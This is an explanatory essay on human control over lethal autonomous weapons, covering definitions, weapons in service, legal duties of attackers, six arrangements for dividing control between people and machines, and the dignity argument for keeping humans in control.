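# Human control of lethal autonomous weapons: the arrangements, the dispute over principle and evidence, and how to measure the harm

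## What autonomous weapons are and where people enter an attack

A lethal autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks. An engagement is one use of force against one target or one chosen group of targets. People still build the weapon, decide what kinds of target it may attack and switch it on, but they do not pick out the particular tank, radar or person it hits.

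Armed forces, lawyers and philosophers have disagreed for well over a decade about whether a machine may make that choice. States have discussed it since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations arms treaty, and in September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That November, states failed to open treaty negotiations because Russia rejected the word "negotiate", as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). They undertook instead to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is still undecided.

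Definitions of autonomous weapons differ mainly in how capable the machine must be. The United States Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this definition depends on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. Britain has used a stricter definition, under which an autonomous system must understand "higher-level intent and direction" and decide on a course of action without human oversight. Christian Enemark's *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, compares the two. Some weapons already in service meet the American definition, but probably nothing yet built meets the British one, which made it easy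 for the Ministry of Defence to say that it had no such weapons. The American definition is more useful here because even quite a simple device can replace a person in choosing targets.

Artificial intelligence and autonomy are therefore different. Enemark gives the example of an armed drone whose software handles take-off, navigation and landing while people choose the target and fire. That drone contains AI but is not an autonomous weapon. A weapon can also choose its own targets without AI, simply by matching a radio signal against a stored list.

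Most of the confusion about autonomous weapons comes from two related technologies, remotely piloted drones and targeting software. A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, but a crew on the ground watches its video, chooses what to attack and releases the missile. Targeting software, usually called a decision-support system, sifts images, intercepted messages and other data and recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. Israel has reportedly used such software in Gaza. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the draft description of autonomous weapons then before the United Nations talks did not cover such software, although some participants in the debate think it raises the same concerns.

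The boundary is harder to find in a network. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes systems in which a sensor collects data, a program analyzes them and a separate weapon strikes, with the parts changing roles from one attack to the next. A program that only advises an officer in one attack could, in the next, send its output to a launcher that fires without a person intervening.

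### One attack, step by step

When a mobile rocket launcher fires on a commander's troops, someone or something first has to find it. This could be a drone crew watching video, a radar that traces the rockets back to their origin, or a program that scans images. The next step is to confirm that the vehicle under the trees is the launcher and not a lorry of about the same size. The commander, perhaps with a military lawyer, then judges whether the law permits an attack on it at that time and place with the weapon available. The strike is then authorised and carried out. Until the weapon lands, it may still be possible to steer it away or abort the strike. Afterwards somebody assesses what it hit, and the decision to fire again or stop depends on that assessment.

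In practice, armies divide these steps among many people. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari describes NATO's process. Political guidance sets which classes of target staff may consider. Analysts locate and describe possible targets, others test the intelligence behind them, and a validation stage determines whether each one is a lawful target. Staff then rank the targets that pass, and just before the strike the unit in the field must confirm that it is aiming at the listed target. For fleeting targets, soldiers learn a compressed version of the same process: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess.

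Machines can do part of nearly every step, and how much they do depends on the weapon. The table compares three cases. The Harpy, in the last column, is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then crashes into it.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Targeting software and a piloted aircraft | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The crew searches by camera | Software flags a candidate | The weapon searches for radar signals |
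| Identify | The crew and analysts decide | Software proposes, a person checks | The weapon compares the signal with a library that people compiled |
| Judge lawfulness | People judge this target | People judge this target | People judge the type of target before launch |
| Authorise | A person approves this strike | A person approves this strike | A person approves the launch |
| Strike | The crew fires | The pilot fires | The weapon dives by itself |
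| Stop | The crew can hold fire | The pilot can hold fire | The weapon aborts if the radar goes silent |
| Assess | People review the video | People review the results | People find out by other means, since the weapon has destroyed itself |

People make all their decisions about a Harpy attack before launch. They choose a category of target, hostile air-defence radars, and limit the attack to a given area and period, but nobody chooses the particular radar that the weapon destroys. Sari points out that neither identification nor selection is left entirely to the machine, even so. People chose the criteria, built the profile that the weapon matches against, and set how close a match has to be.

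### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Four of these duties matter most for autonomous weapons.

Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. A man with a rifle may be a soldier at a roadblock or a herder guarding his goats from thieves. Enemark argues that distinction depends on who is carrying the rifle and why, which a sensor cannot establish just by detecting the rifle's shape.

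Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule allows an attack on an ammunition truck on an empty road, but may forbid it if the truck is beside a crowded market, depending on how much the ammunition matters that day. Enemark doubts that the rule can ever be reduced to a calculation, because there is no common unit for weighing lives against a military gain.

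Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that reduce harm to civilians, such as checking the target, choosing the weapon and the time, and calling off the attack if the facts change. If bombing a bridge at three in the morning achieves the same as bombing it at rush hour, the commander should choose three in the morning.

The law also protects people who are out of the fight. A soldier who has dropped his weapon and raised his hands, or who is unconscious from a wound, is no longer a lawful target, as long as he attempts nothing hostile and does not try to escape. This protection is hard to uphold with any weapon that selects its target well before it strikes, because the target may surrender or be incapacitated in between.

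Autonomy most strongly challenges the duty to verify targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of these rules, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the object being attacked is the one that was classified. Sari calls the last task individuation, and it depends on the facts about the particular object. Even if everyone agrees that rocket launchers are lawful targets, the attacker must still establish whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

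All four tasks can be completed before launch when a person picks the target, but when the weapon picks it, at least the last task has to wait until the weapon is in the air, and the weapon then performs it. Judging proportionality raises the same timing problem, because nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders before knowing where the target is and who is near it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of this law, draws a different conclusion from the same facts. As Sari reports its position, people alone must judge whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they must do so at activation, for every strike the weapon might make across its whole area and running time. The ICRC therefore wants tight limits on targets, area and duration to make such a forecast realistic. Sari objects that the ICRC also expects attackers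 to keep gathering and checking information during an attack, which only the machine is in a position to do when the weapon chooses its own targets. Strictly applied, a rule that people must make every legal judgement before launch would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, a result the ICRC does not accept.

This is a good argument that machines already do some of the checking, but a weaker one that they may do the rest. Confirming that a signal belongs to a known type of radar, as a Harpy does, is a narrow matching task, and where people have confined the weapon to an area with no civilians, their earlier judgement covers most of what could go wrong. Weighing a family's lives against a radar is a different task, and Sari accepts that current systems are widely thought incapable of it. That leaves the designer three options. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person before striking,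 which takes time and defeats much of the purpose. It can attempt the judgement itself. Or it can break off whenever civilians or civilian property would be at risk. This last option is the easiest to engineer, but the weapon will often return or crash without attacking anything.

### Weapons already in service

Land mines and sea mines have long killed people without an operator firing them. Some definitions of autonomous weapons are broad enough to include mines, but the American policy excludes them.

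The oldest autonomous weapons that use sensors and computers are air defence systems. For more than four decades, warships have carried radar-guided guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, within criteria the crew has set. A missile flying just above the waves leaves only seconds to respond, too few for a person to approve each burst. On land, Israel's Iron Dome can select incoming rockets in a similar way, as can the Trophy and Arena systems, which protect individual tanks. The crew usually switches the system on, watches it and halts it if something looks wrong. These weapons mostly shoot at objects with nobody inside, but some can also engage aircraft, and a mistake can then kill the people on board.

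The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun designed to target people. South Korea began funding it in 2003 for the Demilitarized Zone on its border with the North, and its makers, Samsung Techwin and Korea University, had prototypes by 2006. The gun combines heat-sensing cameras, a laser rangefinder and a microphone with a light machine gun. It treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and prompts them for a password. A wrong answer can lead to an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. Accounts differ on how far the gun can act without a person. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic firing mode, but a company spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically at what they detected. In either case, the design relies on a person's location instead of distinguishing combatants from civilians, which is hardest on defectors who do not know the password.

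Loitering munitions search for their targets, so they depend less on a fixed location. The Harpy needs no intelligence about where a radar is and no link to an operator, though it stays within a set time and set boundaries. Enemark worries that circumstances can change within those limits. The Harpy apparently cannot detect that people have approached the radar it is diving at, and an operator cannot always call it off. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, automates more of the task. It learns what a type of target looks like before the mission and compares that with its camera images, so it relies on visual features as a proxy for the legal category. It can also switch to a secondary target if the user's settings allow.

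A fourth type is the drone that steers itself on its final approach. The operator picks a vehicle on the video feed and locks on, and the drone can then reach it even if jamming cuts the radio link. "Fire and forget" missiles have long worked this way. Under the American definitions, such weapons are only semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But the difference from full autonomy can be small, since a drone that loses its lock and is free to find another target is then selecting targets without a person.

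The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were "not yet in widespread development". That fits only a narrow definition that excludes supervised air defences and munitions like the Harpy. The differences between weapons matter more than the definition. A crew-supervised gun that shoots at missiles over open sea raises few of the problems raised by a machine gun that targets people. The ICRC (2026) distinguishes weapons by target and proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

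The technical and legal questions rest on a disagreement about why a person's part in an attack matters. Enemark separates writers who focus on agency, and tend to hold that only humans can make moral decisions, from writers who focus on outcomes and are more open to using a machine if it might do better. The principle view requires human control regardless of casualty figures. On the empirical view, the right division of work between people and machines is the one that evidence shows does the least wrongful harm for the same lawful military purpose. Many states hold a scaled view, which always requires human control but lets its form vary with the weapon, the target and the setting, often with outright bans on some uses. People holding any of these views would often condemn the same weapons, but they may disagree about a machine that, at some particular task, kills fewer civilians than soldiers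 would. The dispute is then over whether the people who use force still owe human control in itself, or whether it is worth having only for its results.

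## How control can be divided between people and machines

People who ask for human control over weapons can mean quite different procedures, from an officer finding a target and firing at it to an officer having ten seconds to stop a machine that has already chosen one. Six arrangements cover most of what armed forces use or engineers have proposed. They differ in who starts an attack, on what information and in how much time, and in what happens if the person does nothing. This last difference matters a great deal because tired, overloaded or disconnected people often do nothing.

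### A person finds and strikes

A soldier or crew carries out every step from finding the target to firing, so there is no attack unless they act. Machines may still supply the pictures and guide the missile.

People may have days to decide on an attack, as in a planned raid, or only moments. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a fighter pilot with seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot knows about the aircraft only through sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for the decision to be truly theirs.

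This arrangement fails when people misinterpret what they see. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, blames fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and builds a story from incomplete information. A watcher who expects to see fighters may mistake the muckrakes people are loading onto a truck for rifles. Slower, deliberate reasoning can correct the mistake, but stress and hurry easily disrupt it.

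### The machine proposes and a person approves

Under approval control, software searches for targets and a person must authorise each attack. The person usually sees an image, a location and perhaps an estimate of the damage. The system does not attack without approval, so the military misses an opportunity if the officer is slow or absent, but no one is killed by default.

Some systems offer a list of possible targets, while others present one target for the officer to approve or reject. Choosing from a list at least makes the officer compare targets. A single proposal is easier to approve without thinking, and approval control fails mostly when approving becomes a reflex. The United States made this point at the United Nations talks. Its statement, reproduced in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), said that an operator "only reflexively pressing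 a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement, if any. That is partly why American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control".

The officer also can't take into account what the software leaves out. If the software shows a vehicle but not the family sheltering behind a wall, the officer will not find the family by studying the screen carefully.

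### The machine acts unless a person stops it

Under supervisory control, the machine selects a target and attacks it unless a watching person intervenes in time. An older military name for this is "command by negation". The arrangement suits defence against missiles, which could destroy a ship before a person gives permission to fire.

A human supervisor can veto an attack only if there is enough time and the veto mechanism works, according to SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written with the ICRC. Even then, the supervisor has to become sure that something is wrong before the time runs out. Sharkey argues that this undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians, because the attack now goes ahead if doubt is unresolved. Sharkey also says the demand for fast vetoes led American Patriot batteries to shoot down a British and an American aircraft during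 the Iraq war.

Most participants in the UN talks agree that human control should mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment, according to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force*.

### People set limits and the machine acts alone

Under control by preset limits, people decide beforehand what types of target the weapon may attack, in what area, for how long and how many times. The weapon then attacks whatever matches. If no one intervenes, it keeps running until it reaches one of those limits.

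The people who set the limits may have had weeks to think and lawyers to consult, but they don't know what the situation will be when the weapon attacks. SIPRI describes a growing distance in time, space and understanding between the decision to switch on a weapon and the force it applies, which could be hours, days or even months later. The longer the weapon runs and the wider the area it covers, the less its users can generally predict whom it will hit.

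SIPRI sorts control measures into limits on the weapon's use, control of its surroundings and human supervision. Once the machine acts alone, only the first two remain. A commander can exclude human targets, rule out unpredictable software or keep civilians out of the area. Crews of Thales's Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, for example, use its autonomous mode only on open water and against fast incoming missiles, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris does little harm (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, 2023). Such favourable surroundings may become less typical, since Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous weapons to more kinds of targets and places.

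Circumstances can change while a weapon is operating within its set limits, as Enemark warned of the Harpy. The weapon also cannot decide to spare someone it could lawfully attack. SIPRI notes that even a weapon programmed to hold fire at a white flag would lack a soldier's ability to adapt to what is happening.

How much a machine decides depends on how loosely people word its limits. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo, which carries out a decision made on the ship that fired it, with a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship. They also imagine an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. All three carry out the final step without a person, but classifying a threat leaves far more to the machine than recognising a particular ship's sound.

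### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey adapted a scale of human control from engineering research on how people supervise machines:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects one target and a person must approve.
4. A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without a person.

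At level 1, a person finds and strikes the target. Levels 2 and 3 are the two versions of approval control, level 4 is supervisory control, and level 5 is control by preset limits. Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal, would accept level 2 if the person has the time and attention to deliberate, and considers the other three unacceptable. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it does not flag. The evidence is an experiment in which people using an interface to redirect cruise missiles in flight became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. A level 2 list can lead to the same error if the software ranks it, since people tend to take the top entry.

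The scale shows clearly how a small change in the interface alters what a person does, but it is less useful for judging whole weapons, because level 5 puts an anti-missile gun in the same class as a drone free to hunt people in a city for a week. Level 1 sets conditions that much ordinary warfare does not meet. Sharkey wants the commander to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, to take an active part in the attack, and to have time to deliberate, the ability to react to changes and a quick way to call the attack off. Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot would struggle to meet those conditions.

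The levels can also be used as a set of options for different situations. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a slightly modified version of the scale in "if-then" rules, which state the kind of shared control the law should require based on the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task. Neither version of the scale has a level at which the machine can refuse a person's instruction.

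### A person decides and the machine may refuse

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known system of this type, the "ethical governor", in the hope that robots could follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers. The governor is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds.

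It lets an attack through only if the attack passes four checks. The robot must have identified the target with at least a set level of certainty. No prohibition may apply, whether from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. At least one order must positively require the attack, since permission alone is not enough. Finally, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does least harm to bystanders, and compares that harm with a ceiling that rises with the target's military importance. In symbols, with *c* for certainty, *F* for prohibitions, *O* for obligations and *h* for expected harm:

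fire only if *c* ≥ *c*min, and no *F* is true, and some *O* is true, and *h* ≤ *h*max

In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would damage either building and selected one that spared both but would probably kill whoever was in the taxi. Arkin's team had invented the blast figures and the limits on acceptable harm for the demonstration. In a real weapon, somebody would have to set those limits, and would in effect be deciding whether an attack could go ahead when it would probably kill people like those in the taxi.

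So far the governor restrains only the robot's own software. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) set out what should happen when a person's decision conflicts with the governor's. If an operator takes direct control and aims at a forbidden target, the system shows a warning that names the violation, and the operator must pull the trigger a second time to fire. If the governor blocks fire outright, two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must each send a separate coded message to lift the block. The system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can stop an attack instantly, without giving a reason.

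An override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes, with two keys | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes, at once | Weapon cannot fire |

Arkin and colleagues think it may be wiser to leave out the two-key override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Without the override, people cannot overrule the machine's refusal to fire.

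The governor's weak point is target identification. Its designers assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately in battle, but if a robot mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, the governor will not apply the prohibition on attacking ambulances. If it wrongly refuses to fire, soldiers under attack could have to find a second key-holder to override the refusal. There is little evidence that any of this improves conduct. To test the module that briefs operators on their legal duties, one of the experimenters played a naive user, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test showed that the program worked, but not that soldiers would behave better with it. Arkin told the journalist Hyman that only the Defense Department could say whether it planned to use the design.

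### Control passes between modes

Many weapons can work under more than one arrangement, so a person or the machine has to decide when to switch. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a surveillance drone that flies itself while a person watches and takes over when civilians come into view. In a variant, the machine also does the watching and calls for a person when it recognises a morally sensitive situation. Firlej and Taeihagh report a similar rule in the 2012 American directive on autonomous weapons, which requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended to either request further human input or end the engagement.

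The danger is that the machine hands over control too late. For example, a self-driving car that suddenly returns the wheel in heavy traffic makes its driver responsible without giving them a real chance to steer. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a person in this position becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a fault in the design.

Control can also pass from the person to the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want this: the radio link may fail, events may move too fast for a person, or there may be too many machines for the available operators. Only the first is easy for an enemy to cause, by jamming the link.

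Losing the communications link affects each arrangement differently. A remote crew that finds its own targets can no longer strike. Under approval control, the weapon cannot attack either, because no approval can reach it. A weapon controlled by preset limits carries on as before. Under supervisory control, the supervisor can no longer veto attacks but the machine still has permission to make them, so the weapon is then controlled only by preset limits, unless its designers have programmed it to stop when it loses contact. Stopping protects civilians from an unsupervised weapon, but it lets an enemy disable the weapon by jamming the link. A compromise is to let the weapon finish attacks that a person has already approved and start no new ones.

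### One supervisor and six proposals a minute

A human supervisor may not be able to keep up with the engagements that a group of weapons proposes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the weapons propose six engagements a minute and that a proper review of each takes 20 seconds. Reviewing all six would take 120 seconds, so one supervisor could review only three of them each minute.

Under approval control, the other three proposals lapse or wait. If they wait, the queue grows by three a minute. After ten minutes it holds 30 proposals, and the supervisor will take another ten minutes to reach the newest, by which time the truck in the picture will probably have moved. Under supervisory control, the other three go ahead without review. If the supervisor has only ten seconds to veto each proposal, no review can be finished in time and all six go ahead.

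Suppose also that one proposal in 20 is a mistake and, optimistically, that the supervisor catches every mistake among the proposals reviewed. In an hour the weapons make 360 proposals, of which 18 are wrong. Under supervisory control, with a veto window long enough for a full review, the nine wrong proposals that nobody reviewed go ahead. Under approval control, none of the wrong proposals go ahead if unreviewed ones lapse, but 171 sound attacks are also lost. The supervisor is equally skilled in both cases. Which arrangement is better depends on what the missed attacks would have achieved and how much harm a wrongful attack does.

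A person who finds targets without a machine's help has no queue of proposals, but at 20 seconds of judgement per target can attack at most three a minute, and fewer once search time is included. With preset limits, nobody reviews individual attacks. All six attacks a minute go ahead, and people must rely on a restriction they chose earlier, such as a cap of ten engagements, which would halt the weapons after 100 seconds. A machine that can refuse an attack does not speed up the person who decides, and its warnings take time to read. A similar filter could help if it screened proposals before they reached the person. If it removed half of them, reviewing the other three would take the supervisor the whole minute, leaving no extra time for a hard case. A system that switches modes might ask for approval at up to three proposals a minute and, above that rate, let the machine deal alone with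 incoming missiles while everything else waits. But a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to grasp a new situation has time for only one full review in that minute.

The six proposals could just as well come from six weapons making one each. On these figures, one person can properly supervise three such weapons. A second supervisor would cover all six only if the proposals arrived evenly and neither person got tired. Cutting each review to ten seconds would also clear the queue, but each proposal would get half the scrutiny.

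Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers use a treadmill and virtual reality to carry out a simulated search-and-rescue mission with unarmed robot dogs. Some said that human control was important but should not require them to approve many of the robot's actions. Participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. More messages from the robots would help with this but add to the work of supervising them. The researchers suggested settling more decisions before the mission.

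| Arrangement | Sharkey's level | If the person does nothing | Six proposals a minute | If the radio link fails | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person finds and strikes | 1 | No attack | Three attacks at most | Remote crew cannot attack | Person misreads the scene |
| Machine proposes, person approves | 2 or 3 | No attack | Three reviewed, three lapse or wait | No new attacks | Approval becomes a reflex |
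| Machine acts, person may veto | 4 | Attack goes ahead | Three reviewed, three go ahead unreviewed | Veto is lost, attacks may continue | Doubt comes too late |
| People set limits, machine acts alone | 5 | Attacks continue within the limits | All six go ahead, up to any cap | No change | Facts change after launch |
| Person decides, machine may refuse | None | No attack | Three attacks at most | Remote person cannot attack | Machine misses a protected target or blocks a lawful attack |
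| Control passes between modes | Varies | Depends on the mode | Three reviewed, the rest follow a fallback rule | Fallback mode takes over | Handover leaves too little time |

### Control before the attack

Soldiers and diplomats usually speak of a human "in the loop" for approval control, "on the loop" for supervisory control and "out of the loop" for control by preset limits. These labels describe only a person's role when the weapon fires, and they are loose enough that "in the loop" can cover every weapon. Arkin, in a paper for the UN's disarmament office, writes that even with a lethal autonomous robot, "at the highest level, a human is still in the loop", because somebody gave the robot its mission.

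The labels also don't show how little the person in the loop may know. *Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian damage and a recommendation on which bombs to use. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the attack. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. Satellite signals then guide the bomb. The pilot typically never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

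One could see this pilot as only obeying a computer or, given a proper briefing, as making an informed decision about a known target. Ekelhof thinks it is better to ask how the whole military organisation keeps control of its targeting, since planners, analysts, lawyers and commanders made the decisions that mattered.

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), a longer study by Ekelhof, draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting, so a program that helps analysts draw up target lists could change human control more than a new missile would, even if a person still fires every shot.

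Control starts earlier still, with the people who build and test the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a "latecomer" who can influence the weapon only as far as its design allows. Firlej and Taeihagh find that the American directive relies heavily on checking hardware and software and on realistic trials. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants. In this scenario, the public asks whether the operator had control but overlooks the planner who had authorised such strikes for remote areas.

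Training matters because operators cannot limit a weapon they do not understand. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* treats knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings as the basis for two further kinds of control: choosing the weapon and its settings, and choosing where and when to use it. Rules of engagement can also help operators exercise control. In Arkin and colleagues' design, the operator must read each order that authorises lethal force, tick it off, and then type their name to accept responsibility. This creates a clear record of who accepted what, although ticking boxes can become as automatic as pressing an approval button.

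Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes from these earlier stages that a weapon could lawfully select targets without direct human input in many situations, if the state followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapon under the conditions at the time. SIPRI warns, however, that spreading control over many people may dilute moral responsibility, so that nobody feels the decision to kill was theirs. Decisions made early also rely on information that may be out of date by the time of an attack. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that people deliberate better beforehand but are better informed at the time, and they recommend settling as much as possible in advance while keeping real-time control for late changes. That is sound advice when operators have a communications link to the weapon and a few seconds to intervene, but autonomy is most attractive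 to armed forces when they lack the link or the time.

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders would set out in detail what an autonomous system may do when no person can follow events. She borrows the idea from the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would prepare by working with the system in exercises and simulations that run at a speed people can follow. A simulation would slow down a defence against cyberattacks so that an officer could work through each decision, and speed up a months-long undersea patrol to keep the officer's attention. For a swarm, commanders would study the results of many simulated runs before deciding what to allow.

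This would make preset limits more carefully considered and give investigators a document to examine after a bad strike. The medical comparison only partly holds, because patients sign directives about their own bodies, while a commander's directive would mostly put other people at risk, including civilians who have not consented. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems will behave predictably enough for a directive to cover what they do.

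## The case for human control as a fixed principle

A weapon that acts alone within preset limits can kill people whom no particular person decided to kill. Supporters of a fixed principle hold that this is wrong however few mistakes the weapon makes. Thomas Nash, then director of the British campaign group Article 36, said that letting a machine decide who lives or dies "crosses a fundamental moral line". IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* quoted him in its report on the launch of the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2013. That year Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that human rights require people to "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. The campaign now has more than 270 member organisations, and its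 *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) again called for a treaty that "rejects the automation of killing".

People who defend human control as a fixed principle usually also argue that machines make too many mistakes, but that argument weakens as machines improve. To justify a fixed principle, they need arguments that would hold even if machines performed better than soldiers. They have sought such arguments in human dignity, responsibility, the law's reliance on human judgement, and public conscience.

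### Where "meaningful human control" came from

By 2013 the British government had promised to keep its weapons under human control without saying what that meant. The group Article 36 tried to make the promise specific in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy that proposed a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". The group has since described this as "legal decision-making and deliberative moral reasoning by human beings" for each attack.

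The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" soon became looser. Masoud Zamani, who teaches international law and writes for the Lieber Institute, finds two uses of it in the 2013 paper itself: a commitment the government should make about each attack, and a test for deciding which weapons to forbid. Others then dropped the words "over individual attacks", as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. Without those words, the phrase could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. The difference matters for a weapon like the Harpy because people control its launch but not which radar it attacks.

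Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to the UN talks, gave the phrase more content. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control either. Roff and Moyes then name four key elements of human control:

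- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting.
- A person acts in good time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable for the result, to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes define timely intervention loosely. Either a person or another system may intervene, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. They are stricter about attacks, requiring control at the lowest level at which somebody must make a legal judgement. A general's order to open a campaign is therefore not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

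But an "attack" has no fixed size in law, as they admit. If a weapon destroys ten radars across a province in one afternoon, a state could call that one attack or ten, and the weapon would need ten human decisions only if the state counted ten attacks. Roff and Moyes see where to draw such lines as a political choice. Zamani concludes that the phrase does not yet provide a clear and enforceable standard.

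### Dignity

The argument from dignity concerns the person who is killed, who may be an enemy soldier and a perfectly lawful target:

1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill that person.
2. Respecting it means that whoever decides to kill must be able to understand what a life is and weigh the reasons for taking it.
3. A machine can do neither. It compares sensor readings with a profile.
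4. So leaving the choice to a machine wrongs the person it kills, whether or not the attack was lawful.

Heyns made the argument in terms of human rights. He held that a machine should have no power of life and death over people because it does not itself live or die. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro compares decisions to kill in war with due process in court. A court that reached every verdict by formula would deny defendants due process even if the verdicts were right, because nobody would have considered their cases. Asaro argues that a killing is similarly arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified.

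The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that even enemies relate to each other as people, and that soldiers acknowledge this, if only minimally, when they decide to shoot. In his view, if an autonomous weapon picks the target, nobody has decided whether that person should live or die, and the relation is missing. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, similarly objects to algorithms that "reduce people to data points".

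One objection to the dignity argument is that soldiers using ordinary weapons can also kill people without considering them. A gunner who shells a map reference may never learn who was there, and a careless soldier may fire into a house without thinking about the family inside. These deaths seem no more dignified than deaths caused by an autonomous weapon.

Defenders can answer that somebody chose the missile's target and could have asked who was inside. The careless soldier could have stopped to think and had a duty to, which is why we condemn him. A machine lacks that capacity, so it cannot neglect to use it. This is a real difference between human and machine killers, but it does less to show that the humans' victims were treated with dignity. If dignity requires that somebody actually considers the person's death, the family in the house did not get that. If it only requires that somebody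 could have considered it, the standard is so low that a commander who studied the area before releasing an autonomous weapon might meet it too.

Sparrow accepts that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. This makes the argument easier to defend, because people care a great deal about conventions for treating enemies and the dead, but also less fixed, because conventions change. The argument has one clear advantage over a count of wrongful deaths, because it covers soldiers, whose lawful killing the count would leave out.

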